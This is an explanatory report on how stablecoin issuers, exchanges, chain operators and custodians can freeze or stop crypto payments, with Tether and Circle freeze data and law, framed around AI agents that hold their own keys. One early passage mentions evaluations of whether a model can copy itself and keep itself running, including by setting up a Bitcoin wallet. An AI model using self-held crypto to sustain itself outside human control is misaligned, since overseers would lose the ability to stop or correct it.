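# Stablecoin freezes, mixer sanctions and exchange identity checks: what they can reach when an AI agent holds its own crypto

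## Wallet keys, kinds of crypto asset, and who else can stop a payment

A cryptocurrency is a form of money whose ledger, the blockchain, is stored in identical copies on many computers that update it under common rules. Each balance belongs to an address, which is a string of characters rather than a name. Anyone who knows the address's private key, a secret number, can spend the balance.

Who can stop a crypto payment depends on which asset it is and who holds the key. Ordinary money mostly moves through banks, which governments use as a control point. Banks must check who their customers are ("know your customer", or KYC), and they can hold up a transfer or freeze an account. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that blockchains lack this control point by design, and that the lack becomes more serious once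 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, have crypto to spend. The claim that there is no control point is close to right for bitcoin but, as Marino and Juels partly concede, not for the dollar tokens issued by Tether and Circle, because those companies can freeze them.

### Making a key

A private key is a randomly chosen number of about 256 bits. *Keys, Addresses*, a chapter of an O'Reilly Bitcoin textbook, describes making one by tossing a coin 256 times and writing down the results as ones and zeros. The number must be below a constant slightly smaller than 2^256, and in the very rare case that it isn't, the tosses are repeated. Wallet software gets its random bits from the operating system instead and makes a key in a fraction of a second.

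The software derives the address from the key in two further steps. It first multiplies a fixed point G on an elliptic curve by the key k to get the public key, K = k × G. This calculation is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work out k from K. The software then hashes K, which scrambles it into a short fingerprint. On Ethereum, the best-known chain after Bitcoin, the address is the last 20 bytes of that hash, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's documentation.

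All of this works offline. No registry hands out addresses, and none is needed to prevent duplicates. Two people could in theory pick the same number, but 20 bytes allow for about 1.5 × 10^48 addresses. If a billion of those held money and somebody tried a trillion keys every second, finding a key to any one of them would take about 5 × 10^19 years on average. The chain has no sign-up step either, and an address typically first appears in the ledger when somebody pays it.

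*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from an academic blockchain consortium, lists the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of crypto most directly relevant to AI. The network verifies the payer by checking that the signature is valid, and a program can produce a valid signature as well as a person can. Ethereum's protocol does not check whether a human controls an account. Its documentation page *Transactions* describes an ordinary account as "managed by a human", but only to distinguish it from a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain that can hold and send crypto by its own rules.

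AI evaluators already treat creating a wallet key as an elementary skill. Marino and Juels point out that recent tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep itself running include setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Funding the wallet is harder, because a new address is empty and filling it usually takes a counterparty.

### From signature to block

Suppose a program has to pay a supplier one ether, Ethereum's own currency. It writes an instruction that gives the recipient, the amount, the highest fee it will pay and a sequence number that stops anyone from replaying the payment. It then signs the instruction with the private key. Nobody else is involved up to this point.

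The program then sends the signed instruction to a node, one of the computers that keep a copy of the ledger. The program can run its own node or use a company's. That first node checks the signature and the balance (*the lifecycle of a transaction*, from the security firm Cyfrin), and the payment joins a public pool of pending transactions.

About 90% of Ethereum blocks come from an auction, described in *ePBS, distilled* (mike, 2026), a post on Ethereum's research forum. Builders assemble pending transactions into candidate blocks and bid to have them used. A relay collects the bids. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator (an operator who has put up ether as a deposit) to propose the next block. This proposer asks the relay for the winning bid and signs it without seeing the transactions, and the relay publishes the block. Four seconds into the 12-second slot, a committee of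 around 30,000 other validators votes on the block. It counts as final after roughly 13 minutes, once two-thirds of all validators have backed it. *Transactions* estimates that reversing it then would take an attack costing many billions of dollars.

By this point, a node operator, a builder, a relay and a proposer have all handled the payment. Any of them could have declined it, but none can stop it alone. If one builder leaves the payment out, it stays in the pool, and twelve seconds later a different proposer gets a turn, perhaps with a different builder's block. A proposer can also skip the auction and assemble a block itself. Allen and colleagues call this property censorship resistance and say that blockchains provide it "in principle". That qualification is fair because a large enough group of refusing operators can delay a payment, and one has to measure by how much.

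The parties that handle an Ethereum payment may change somewhat. An upgrade named Glamsterdam will build the relay's job as trusted go-between into Ethereum's own rules, but in late November 2026 it still had no date for the live network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). mike expects the relays to register as builders and keep operating. Bitcoin's process is simpler because miners both assemble the blocks and add them to the chain.

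The sender of an Ethereum transaction pays the fee in ether (0.0042 ether for a simple transfer, at the illustrative prices in *Transactions*), even when the payment is in another token. To send dollar tokens, an address therefore also needs a little ether, or someone willing to cover the fee.

### Coins, tokens and who has power over them

Bitcoin and ether are native coins, meaning each is its chain's own currency and has no issuer. Ethereum stores four things about an account: a transaction counter, the ether balance, and two hashes that refer to any code and stored data. It has no field for marking an account as frozen, and no company has the authority to mark one.

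An issued token, by contrast, exists inside a smart contract that keeps its own table of who owns how much. To pay with one, the holder signs a transaction addressed to the contract, with the recipient and the amount in the attached data, and the chain runs the contract's code. If that code checks senders against a blacklist, a transfer from a listed address fails and the balances stay the same, even though the signature is valid and every builder and validator has processed the transaction correctly.

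The best-known tokens of this type are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, stablecoins that aim to stay worth one dollar. Both issuers can freeze an address by adding it to such a blacklist. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, includes the power to freeze or burn tokens and lists of addresses that a token's contract blocks among the good practices in its *Targeted report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets*.

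Some stablecoins have no freeze function. BOLD, from a project called Liquity, is the clearest current case. Pecek (2026) writes in *BOLD Receives A- Rating from Bluechip* that its contracts contain no blacklist or freeze function and that nobody holds administrator keys. This is the project's description of its own product, but ChainSecurity, an outside auditor, also describes the system as designed to be immutable, meaning that nobody, including its developers, can alter it. Even a token that nobody can freeze is worth less to its holder if somebody can freeze its collateral. BOLD is backed by ether and two tokens that represent ether earning interest in staking services. Those two tokens have their own contracts and makers, so Pecek's phrase "no centralized control" is a little too strong.

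DAI, an older stablecoin, is also immutable, according to Rune Christensen, who co-founded the project behind it. CoinDesk (2024) reported an outcry among users over a freeze function in its successor, USDS. Christensen confirmed that the option was in the code, but said that it would be off at launch and that nobody had to switch from DAI. An issuer can thus have the power to freeze a token for years without using it, so a holder who wants to know the risk has to check the code as well as the issuer's record of freezes.

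A wrapped token represents an asset held on another blockchain. Bitcoin can't move on Ethereum, so for WBTC a custodian holds bitcoin and issues one Ethereum token for each coin. Holders can exchange the tokens for bitcoin through an approved merchant. Bridges, services that move assets between chains, often work the same way, locking the original on one chain and issuing a copy on the other. Bitcoin has no issuer, but someone who holds a wrapped version relies on the custodian or bridge to redeem it.

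How much power that somebody has varies a good deal, even between two tokens that both represent bitcoin:

- **WBTC.** A group of firms controls the contract jointly. In ChainSecurity's *Security Audit of WBTC DAO’s Smart Contracts* (2018), the auditors wrote that this group "has absolute power": it can pause every transfer and change the rules for creating and redeeming tokens. It can't pick out one address, however. Mike Belshe, head of the custodian BitGo, at one point said that WBTC had no freeze function at all, and a member of the governing group corrected him. The check of the contract in Protos' *How involved is Justin Sun with WBTC’s new custodian BiT Global?* found a pause that stops all tokens at once. To stop one thief, the group would have to stop everybody.
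- **cbBTC.** Coinbase, the American exchange, issues this one. In Coinbase's *cbBTC White Paper* the company lists separate roles for blacklisting a single address, for pausing all transfers and for replacing the contract's code, each of which needs sign-off from several people.

The third of those Coinbase roles shows that some smart contracts can be changed after they are put on the chain. Many contracts have an upgrade key, and whoever holds it can change the contract. Marino and Juels repeat the common claim that even the creator cannot do this, which is true only of immutable contracts.

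Privacy coins such as Zcash are native coins, so they have no issuer, but they can also hide the details of a payment. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, anyone can see which address paid which, and how much. Zcash can hide this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a transaction followed the rules without revealing its contents. An operator who wanted to refuse payments from a particular address would then have no address to check against its list. An exchange can still decline to handle the coin at all.

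### Who holds the key

Everything so far assumes self-custody, in which the owner holds the private key and no company has to approve a payment. Regulators tend to call a self-custody wallet "unhosted". The alternative is a custodial wallet, an account with a company that holds the key and pays out on the customer's instruction. Most exchange accounts are custodial. The customer has a claim on the company, which may pool customers' coins or lend them out.

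*Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, presents the choice between self-custody and a custodian mainly as a choice between two ways of losing money. A self-custodian who loses the key loses the coins, since nobody can issue a replacement. A custodian's customer may lose them if the company fails or is hacked. The choice also affects who can stop a payment, because a custodian can refuse to make it. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* (2026) notes, for instance, that Coinbase's user agreement lets it suspend accounts. Courts and police can also reach a customer's assets by giving orders to the company. With self-custody there is no such company to order. A court can order the owner to pay, which works if it can find the owner and the owner has something to fear from a court.

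Strictly, a wallet is the software through which somebody uses an account. The maker of a self-custody app can withdraw the app, but the user can load the same key into another one. Only a wallet provider that holds the key, or a necessary part of it, can block a payment. The provider of an agent wallet, which lets an AI agent pay without a person approving each payment, may or may not have that power.

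Others can also exert control where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money. An on-ramp is a service that turns dollars or euros into crypto, and an off-ramp turns it back. Exchanges do both, and many countries legally require them to carry out KYC checks. A mixer is a service or contract that breaks the visible link between the address that pays in and the one that takes out, which makes it harder for an exchange to tell where a deposit came from. OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, publishes a list of blocked persons and their known crypto addresses. The list takes effect through the issuers, exchanges and operators that follow it, because OFAC cannot directly control any blockchain.

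### Who can stop what

The table below shows only whether a party has the power to stop an asset. The remaining sections cover how well each power works in practice. "Chain operators" are builders, relays, validators and miners, and "bridge" includes the custodian behind a wrapped token.

| Asset | Issuer | Chain operators | Bridge | Exchange | Wallet provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native coin (bitcoin, ether) | No issuer | Can leave payments out of their own blocks | Only copies on other chains | Balances it holds; can refuse deposits | Only if it holds the key |
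| Issued stablecoin (USDT, USDC) | Yes, one address at a time | As for native coins | Only copies on other chains | Balances it holds; can refuse deposits | Only if it holds the key |
| USDS | Freeze option in the code; the plan was to launch with it off | As for native coins | Only copies on other chains | Balances it holds; can refuse deposits | Only if it holds the key |
| Stablecoin without a freeze function (DAI, BOLD) | No | As for native coins | Only copies on other chains | Balances it holds; can refuse deposits | Only if it holds the key |
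| Wrapped bitcoin: WBTC | All tokens at once, not one address | As for native coins | Custodian can withhold the bitcoin | Balances it holds; can refuse deposits | Only if it holds the key |
| Wrapped bitcoin: cbBTC | Yes, one address or all tokens | As for native coins | Coinbase, also the custodian, can withhold the bitcoin | Balances it holds; can refuse deposits | Only if it holds the key |
| Privacy coin (Zcash) | No issuer | Cannot single out a hidden payment by address | Only copies on other chains | Balances it holds; can refuse the coin altogether | Only if it holds the key |

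## How stablecoin issuers freeze and destroy tokens

Tether and Circle can each stop an address from spending their dollar tokens. Tether can also delete the frozen balance and create the same amount elsewhere, but Circle has no way to delete frozen tokens. This limit became a problem in November 2026, when American prosecutors went to court over $1.1 billion of frozen USDC that Circle could not hand over.

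### Tether's three functions

The USDT contract on Ethereum contains a table that marks each address as blacklisted or not. *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), a guide by the blockchain security firm BlockSec, explains the three functions that act on this table. Anyone can read the contract's source code, for example at Alchemy, a company that makes tools for blockchain developers.

The function addBlackList marks an address as blacklisted and records a public event. The address keeps its balance, but payments from it fail because the transfer function checks every sender against the blacklist. OpenZeppelin, which audited the code, noted that the programmers had to write this check into the transfer functions by hand, and called this bad design. A programmer who added another way to transfer tokens would have to remember to include the check.

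The check covers only the sender, so a frozen address can still receive USDT. The payer's wallet shows a successful transfer, but the recipient can't move the money. *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), a study of the blacklist by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that close to three in ten frozen addresses kept receiving payments. Payers can avoid this because the contract lets anyone check whether an address is frozen before sending to it.

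A freeze applies to one token on one chain. The private key still works, so the address can keep sending ether or any other token it holds. USDT on Tron, a cheaper chain that carries most USDT transfers, has its own contract and blacklist.

Tether reverses a freeze by calling removeBlackList, which takes the address off the blacklist. The holder can then spend whatever balance is left. While the freeze lasts, however, Tether can destroy the balance with the third function, destroyBlackFunds. The deployed code, which BlockSec reproduces, checks that the address is on the blacklist, then sets its whole balance to zero and lowers the total supply of USDT by the same amount. The function can't delete only part of a balance, so it also destroys any USDT that strangers sent to the address after the freeze.

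Suppose a thief's address holds 1,000 stolen USDT. Tether's contract has no function for sending those tokens back to the victim, so Tether freezes the address, destroys the tokens and creates 1,000 new ones with a function named issue. *Tether USDT smart contract* (rya-sge, 2025) lists issue as crediting the contract's owner, so Tether then has to send the new tokens to the victim in an ordinary transfer. The code doesn't require Tether to create the new tokens or send them. Bitquery points out that if Tether stops after destroying the old ones, the holder's claim on its reserves disappears and the reserves stay where they are.

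### Who signs for Tether

Bitquery writes that "a single key that Tether holds" controls both the freeze and destroy functions. BlockSec describes a multi-signature wallet, which acts only after several keyholders approve. Both descriptions stem from a condition named onlyOwner, which allows each of the three functions to run only when called from the one address the contract stores as its owner. Bitquery is right that the token's code requires no further approval.

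The owner address can itself be a smart contract that collects approvals from several people before making the call, rather than an account with its own private key. Tether uses this arrangement, so several signers control the one address that manages the blacklist on each chain. BlockSec counted 8,310 freeze proposals that Tether's owner wallets carried out on Ethereum and Tron between November 2017 and February 2026. An owner with a single key would have made the calls directly, without proposals.

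This protects Tether against one stolen key or one rogue employee, but it slows freezes down. A freeze first appears on the chain as a proposal that anyone can see, and it takes effect only when enough signers have approved it. Some holders have emptied their addresses before that happened. Bitquery's statement that the code gives the holder no warning is true of the token contract but not of the whole process.

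The owner can also pause all USDT transfers on the chain, or retire the contract and name a successor. Blacklisted addresses could stay frozen after a move to a new contract, because other contracts, "including upgraded Tether", can read the same blacklist, according to a comment in the source code.

### Circle's blacklist

USDC's published code for Ethereum has separate roles for the powers that USDT's code gives to one owner. The blacklister can block or unblock addresses, while other roles can pause the token, authorise minting or upgrade the code. The transfer function checks the recipient as well as the sender, so a payment to a blacklisted address fails and the payer keeps the money.

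USDC has no equivalent of Tether's destroyBlackFunds function. A company with minting rights can burn tokens, but only its own. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6 billion from the exchange Binance, and Circle froze the part that was in USDC, at 36 addresses on 18 blockchains. On 23 November, the US government asked a court to declare these tokens forfeit (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). According to the complaint, quoted in *Binance Hack* (Marquez, 2026), Circle "does not have the technical ability to transfer" the tokens out of the blocked addresses. Circle has agreed to issue replacement USDC to the government if the court orders forfeiture.

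The original tokens would stay on the ledger. The supply figure would include both the originals and the replacements unless Circle corrected it, although Circle should owe a dollar only on each replacement. Marquez writes that Circle's reserve and supply reports will deserve scrutiny. Circle would also have to block the 36 addresses permanently, since unblocking one would put the same dollars into circulation twice.

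Circle cannot move the tokens because its current code does not allow it. Circle can upgrade that code on Ethereum, so it could in principle add a destroy function there. It would then have to make a similar change on each of the other chains, some of which handle tokens quite differently.

The two contracts compare as follows on Ethereum:

| | USDT | USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze or unfreeze one address | Yes | Yes |
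| Frozen address can still receive the token | Yes | No |
| Issuer can delete a frozen balance | Yes, but only all of it | No |
| Issuer can send frozen tokens to someone else | No | No |
| How the value can reach a victim or a government | Tether destroys the balance, issues new tokens to itself and sends them on | Circle issues replacements and the originals stay frozen |
| Who can call the freeze function | One owner address, with several signers behind it | The blacklister, a role separate from minting and upgrading |

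### What sets off a freeze

No court or police force can operate the blacklist itself. It has to get the issuer to act, and a request is often enough.

A sanctions listing is the most predictable trigger for a freeze. Since December 2023, Tether has had a policy, which BlockSec calls voluntary, of freezing the wallets of anyone on OFAC's list. When OFAC listed the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, Circle blocked the listed addresses, but Tether did not, saying it had received no specific request and was waiting for instructions from law enforcement.

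It helps to freeze tokens before listing an address publicly, because the listing alerts the holder. In April 2026, according to BlockSec, Tether coordinated with US authorities to freeze two Tron addresses holding $344 million, and OFAC then listed them as property of Iran's central bank. In July the US Treasury announced four more Iranian addresses, and Tether froze them within hours.

When police request a freeze, it can happen long before a judge is involved. Tether freezes addresses during investigations and does not require a court order. In one forfeiture complaint, the US Department of Justice seeks USDT that includes about 1.87 million tokens from three Ethereum addresses. The tokens were frozen on 25 August 2023, eleven months before the seizure warrant of 29 July 2024. The complaint says they were frozen "by the government", although only Tether could have frozen them. After the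 warrant, the government received "an equivalent amount" of USDT, which is consistent with Tether's usual practice of destroying frozen tokens and issuing replacements.

Self-custody does not protect the holder from this. Another US Department of Justice complaint describes 868,247 USDT previously held at two self-custody addresses on Tron. The FBI obtained the money through Tether, without needing the private keys, and the US Marshals now have it.

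An issuer may freeze tokens before a court orders it to keep them frozen. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) describes a balance that an issuer freezes voluntarily, a court then restrains and prosecutors later try to forfeit. An American court issued a temporary restraining order for the Binance USDC on 12 November, with the consent of Circle and Binance. A court in Abu Dhabi separately ordered Circle and 17 other firms to keep stolen tokens frozen and set another hearing for 1 December, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026).

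The remaining trigger is the issuer's own judgment. Tether monitors the chain for signs of scams, phishing and theft, but it doesn't publish its reasons for individual freezes, so outsiders can't sort them by cause. BlockSec believes that this monitoring accounts for more frozen addresses than either government requests or sanctions listings, because Tether blacklisted 4,163 addresses in 2025, far more than any published count of official requests, and most of the amounts were small. This evidence is thin, since one police request can name dozens of addresses and a police case against a scam ring would also be likely to involve small balances.

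### Stated policies and complaints

*Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* reports that Tether's legal terms let it freeze tokens where the law requires it or where Tether "deems it prudent". The second condition could justify almost any freeze. Basis Desk's *How Stablecoin Issuers Freeze On-Chain Addresses* (2026) describes both issuers as locking assets "under legal compulsion", which understates Tether's discretion.

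Circle's terms also give it discretion, as quoted in *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a page by a criminal defence practice in Tampa. Circle may freeze USDC that someone sends to or receives from a blocked address, and may close that person's account. The holder may also lose the right to redeem the tokens for dollars. A legal order from a government authority may require Circle to freeze USDC or surrender the dollars behind it.

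In practice, Circle uses its blacklist much less than Tether does. By Bitquery's count, Tether had blacklisted 3,068 addresses on Ethereum by August 2026, and Circle had blacklisted 808. The gap may partly reflect who uses each token, so it doesn't reliably show how willing each company is to freeze.

Some critics say Tether freezes too much, and others say it freezes too little. Lawyers for holders whose tokens were frozen say it freezes too much. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, by the British law firm EMM Legal, warns that an exchange or a company treasury can lose access to its money because a customer paid it with tainted tokens. The holder often gets no explanation and is left, in the firm's words, "in a void of information".

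Fraud victims complain that issuers freeze too little. *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes a man named Mungekar who lost his retirement savings. He sent Tether the address that had received his money. Tether replied that it was sorry but "not in a position to determine the validity of these transfers". Four tracing experts told ICIJ that USDT from the address was going to Huione, a Cambodian group that the US Treasury had by then called a critical node for money laundering.

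Tether's reply is easier to defend as a general rule than in this case. A company that froze addresses without checking the reports it received would soon freeze the funds of people who had been falsely reported. But Tether already works with tracing firms that could have checked where the money was going, and its terms would have allowed a freeze.

Circle uses its blacklist sparingly, and critics, notably the blockchain investigator ZachXBT, have accused it of leaving stolen USDC unfrozen for too long. An issuer that waits for a legal order decides less often for itself who is guilty, but it also gives thieves more time. Tether has broader discretion, so it can act sooner if its staff choose to.

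### What the law requires

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, made the ability to freeze a legal requirement for American stablecoins. Issuers must have the technical means to carry out a "lawful order" and must obey one. According to the definition quoted in *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a lawful order is a "final and valid" order or similar requirement under federal law, from a court or an authorised federal agency, requiring someone to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of stablecoins. The Act also requires the order to identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity and to be open to review or appeal.

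Much of what triggers freezes today does not meet the Act's definition of a lawful order, including emails from detectives, requests from foreign police forces and alerts from tracing companies. The Act sets a minimum and does not stop Tether or Circle from freezing tokens on weaker grounds. The review it provides for applies only to lawful orders, so it does not help a holder whose tokens an issuer froze on its own initiative.

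The word "burn" could be a problem for Circle, because its present code makes it impossible to carry out an order to burn frozen USDC. Its replacement scheme would still get the government its money.

The Act gave regulators a year to write the detailed rules. It takes effect 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules, or on 18 January 2027 if that comes first. It bars American trading platforms from offering stablecoins from foreign issuers such as Tether unless the issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. It can't reach BOLD in the same way, because nobody can add a freeze function to BOLD's contracts.

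The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) requires stablecoin issuers to hold a licence and sufficient reserves and to redeem tokens on demand. The duty to freeze funds comes mainly from EU sanctions regulations, which bind everyone under EU jurisdiction who holds a sanctioned person's funds. BlockSec notes that Tether has not sought a MiCA licence for USDT, and that this limits the token's availability on regulated European platforms. An EU regulator that wants USDT frozen therefore cannot threaten to revoke a MiCA licence, and depends on Tether's cooperation or on a court that Tether will obey.

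BlockSec also cites Hong Kong's Stablecoins Ordinance, in force since August 2025, as evidence that freezing has become an obligation. The firm interprets the ordinance's money laundering rules as requiring issuers to block sanctioned addresses. But the ordinance covers overseas issuers only if their tokens track the Hong Kong dollar, and Tether's USDT tracks the US dollar. American rules matter far more for Tether.

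### How a holder can contest a freeze

A holder whose address is frozen first has to find out who initiated the freeze. EMM Legal distinguishes freezes that Tether decided on itself from those that followed a police request or a sanctions listing, because the holder has to approach a different body in each case. If the police requested the freeze, the holder has to persuade the investigators, while a sanctioned holder has to deal with the sanctions authority.

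To appeal one of Tether's own freezes, the holder writes to Tether. Bitquery found no published appeal procedure, but according to EMM Legal, a successful request typically documents where the money came from and what the payment was for, and confirms who ultimately owns the money. The holder also has to show that the address was only near the suspicious activity and not involved in it.

Bitquery counted 1,303 releases among 11,045 blacklisted addresses since 2017, or about 12%. The odds of release are therefore poor, but better than EMM Legal suggests when it writes that only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have ever come off the list. That figure matches BlockSec's for a narrower measure, the share of addresses Tether froze in 2025 that it released before the end of that year.

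A holder can go to court, but the process is slow. EMM Legal suggests claiming ownership of the tokens and seeking an urgent injunction if Tether might destroy them. Once the tokens are destroyed, the holder can claim only compensation, which the firm considers a much harder case to make. If the US government has started forfeiture proceedings, BlockSec points to the innocent-owner defence, which broadly protects people who did not know about the crime. Until the government files, the holder has no such proceedings to join, and the wait can be long. In the Ethereum case above, the warrant came eleven months after the freeze. A September 2026 suit concerns 42.4 million USDT that Tether also froze months before a warrant.

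All of these routes need a person or company to come forward. An AI agent that holds its own key can sign a message to prove it controls the address, but it can't by itself supply identity papers or confirm a beneficial owner. Unless somebody with legal standing claims the money on its behalf, a mistaken freeze is likely to be permanent in practice. An agent that sells services to strangers also faces the problem EMM Legal describes, because it may not know where its customers' tokens came from.

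### The plan to freeze before anyone complains

On 12 November 2026 Tether, Tron and the tracing company Chainalysis announced a joint Digital Crime Task Force to look for criminal USDT on Tron without waiting for a victim to report it. In *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*, written for the Korean site Wikitree, 채 (2026) reports that Chainalysis will provide investigators, blockchain data and AI-based tracing tools, Tron will provide the network on which the transfers take place, and Tether will freeze the tokens at the addresses they identify.

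The task force will turn suspicious activity into leads for investigators, coordinate freezes with the authorities, and take tips and freeze requests directly from police. Its targets range from romance scams and drug sales to North Korean hackers, and its stated priority is to act faster once it spots a suspicious transfer. An important open question is how much evidence Tether will require before it freezes an address that no agency has asked about, since a lower standard would freeze the tokens of more thieves and more bystanders.

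Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, justified the plan by saying that criminals now use AI to move faster than ever and that waiting for victims to report is no longer enough. In support, Chainalysis reported that scam operations with on-chain links to AI vendors took in an average of $3.2 million each in 2025, about four and a half times as much as those without such links. AI may not have caused the difference, because large scam operations can more easily afford AI services.

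The choice of Tron is easier to justify. TRM Labs, a rival of Chainalysis, examined 34 casinos around Sihanoukville, a Cambodian city known for its scam compounds, and found that they had received $1.07 billion in crypto between 1 January and 7 September. 99.9% of it was USDT on Tron.

Tether and Tron previously ran a similar effort, the T3 Financial Crime Unit, with TRM Labs. TRON DAO's *$450 Million Frozen And Counting* quoted the Financial Action Task Force as calling the unit an "invaluable resource" for law enforcement. Bloomberg reported on 4 November that the unit had closed at the end of August, and that an unnamed source blamed slow responses and poor coordination. Chainalysis takes TRM's place in the new task force. The announcement of the new task force included no timetable and no independently verified results.

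## How much issuer freezes catch

Between November 2017 and August 2026, Tether froze addresses that held $5.85 billion in USDT, though a lot of money had already left them by then. After the Binance theft of October 2026, Tether and Circle stopped about $2.4 billion of the stolen $6.4 billion within roughly an hour, but they could not stop the bitcoin and ether.

### The record of USDT freezes

The figures up to August come from a Bitquery study of every USDT freeze on Ethereum and Tron from the first one to 12 August 2026. The public record of a freeze includes the address but not its balance, so Bitquery calculated each balance from all the USDT transfers in and out of the address before the freeze took effect.

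Bitquery could check its reconstructed amounts because the contract publishes the amount whenever Tether destroys a balance. The two matched to the cent in 2,270 of 2,288 cases. The amounts are therefore reliable, but some of the conclusions Bitquery draws from them are less reliable.

| | Ethereum | Tron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses frozen | 3,058 | 7,987 | 11,045 |
| Of these, empty when frozen | 379 | 1,791 | 2,170 |
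| USDT held when frozen | $2.01 billion | $3.83 billion | $5.85 billion |
| Addresses whose balance Tether destroyed | 1,270 | 1,164 | 2,434 |
| USDT destroyed | $854 million | $581 million | $1.43 billion |
| Addresses later released | 345 | 958 | 1,303 |

About one frozen address in five was already empty. Among the others, the median balance was $53,300 on Ethereum and $64,744 on Tron, but the top 1% of addresses held more than 40% of the value on each chain. A single Tron address held $213 million.

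Tether freezes funds far more often than it used to. Bitquery counts 246 freezes in 2020, 715 in 2023 and 4,166 in 2025. It counts another 3,061 in the first seven and a half months of 2026, 87% of them on Tron.

About a quarter of the amount frozen has been destroyed, sometimes long after the freeze. On 18 June 2025 Tether destroyed just under $196 million at eight addresses in 24 seconds, the most it has destroyed in a day. Tether had frozen the largest of those balances, $87 million, 19 months earlier, in November 2023.

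People paid another $918 million into these addresses after the freeze. That money is stuck too, and it isn't part of the $5.85 billion. Some of the payers may have been victims of the same fraud that led to the freeze, but the ledger doesn't show why anyone paid.

### Escape share and response time

The escape share is the fraction of the money received by an address that left before the freeze. Bitquery sorted the frozen addresses by response time, the time from an address's first incoming payment to when Tether froze it.

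| Response time | Escape share, Ethereum | Escape share, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery concludes that Tether's success depends "almost entirely" on how quickly it acts. Among addresses frozen within a week, those on Ethereum still held 59% of the money and those on Tron only 28%. So Bitquery's statement that most of the money is still there when Tether freezes within a week holds for Ethereum but not for Tron. The Tron figure is the more useful guide to what a quick freeze now catches, because Tron accounts for nearly nine in ten of this year's freezes.

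On Ethereum, the escape share was level between addresses that Tether froze after one to four weeks and those it froze after one to six months, contrary to Bitquery's claim that the share rises at every step on both chains.

A more basic problem with reading the table as a measure of the money lost to delay is that the escape share tends to rise with the age of any busy address, whether or not its owner is trying to evade a freeze. Bitquery acknowledges that its figures include ordinary spending as well as flight. Suppose an address receives $1,000 at the start of every week and pays it all out just before the next payment. The escape share is zero if Tether freezes the address in the first week, 75% in the fourth and 96% in the 26th, but Tether catches $1,000 each time. If the payments came from fraud victims, an earlier freeze would have stopped later ones from getting out only if the fraudster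 had kept using the same address.

The study's other evidence also suggests that a late freeze can still catch the money. No money had left the median frozen Ethereum address. The share of these addresses that Tether froze within a week of their first payment never exceeded about 28% in any year, so at least a fifth were frozen later than that with all their money still there. Many holders evidently leave USDT in place for weeks or months.

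At the other extreme, ten addresses received 29.4% of all the money that ever reached the frozen addresses, and each passed on more than 97% of what it received. They distort the overall figures (81.1% escaped on Ethereum and 98.5% on Tron) so much that Bitquery asks readers not to treat those figures as findings. Bitquery considers its comparison by response time safe from this problem, but a few large addresses could dominate one group's figure just as easily, because it is also a share of dollars.

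Bitquery traced the money that had escaped from addresses Tether froze quickly, and found that $629 million went to other addresses that Tether later froze, 2.4 times as much as reached all the exchanges Bitquery could identify. Tether presumably caught part of that $629 million in the second freeze, so the escape share overstates how much escaped permanently. Bitquery could identify the destination of only about two-fifths of the escaped money on Ethereum and less than a quarter on Tron.

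These figures cover only addresses that Tether eventually froze. They leave out criminal USDT that moved only through addresses nobody noticed, so Tether probably catches a smaller share of all criminal USDT than the table suggests.

Tether has not become quicker at freezing addresses. On Ethereum, the share of freezes that came within a week of the address's first payment peaked at 27.7% in 2023 and was 20.7% in 2026. On Tron it was 18.1%. An address may have been idle or in honest use for months before the crime, so a freeze that looks slow by this measure could have been a prompt response to a police request.

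### Sanctioned addresses

Tether had frozen all 80 Ethereum addresses and all 100 Tron addresses on the US Treasury's sanctions list. Bitquery takes this as evidence that the delays elsewhere are "a detection problem" rather than indifference to enforcement. No government publishes a list of the other 10,865 addresses, so someone has to find them before Tether can freeze them.

The 180 addresses show that Tether acts on a published list, but they are less helpful in explaining the rest, partly because they make up under 2% of the total. In other cases, somebody found the address and told Tether, which still did nothing. ICIJ reported one such complaint, from the fraud victim Mungekar. How often this happens is unknown, but Tether's standard of proof must account for some of the delay.

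An address can appear in the count of 180 even if its owner emptied it before the freeze, so complete coverage also doesn't mean that Tether caught the money. Bitquery tried to measure the delay between each address's sanctions listing and its freeze, but gave up because OFAC publishes the date it listed a person or group, not the date it added each address. Calculating from the person's or group's listing date gave a median delay of 2,773 days and put some freezes 16 years after a listing that predated the blockchain the addresses are on.

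The sanctioned set has only 100 Tron addresses, so Bitquery can't be right that it includes 131 belonging to ISIL-Khorasan, an Islamic State affiliate. The 131 probably come from a wider group of 411 frozen addresses that labelling companies associate with sanctions. OFAC has published only 180 of the 411.

### Mistaken freezes

The 1,303 addresses that Tether later released held about $751 million in total when frozen. Bitquery calls them "a false-positive population", meaning people caught by mistake. Its evidence is that labelling companies had only ever flagged four of the addresses as illicit.

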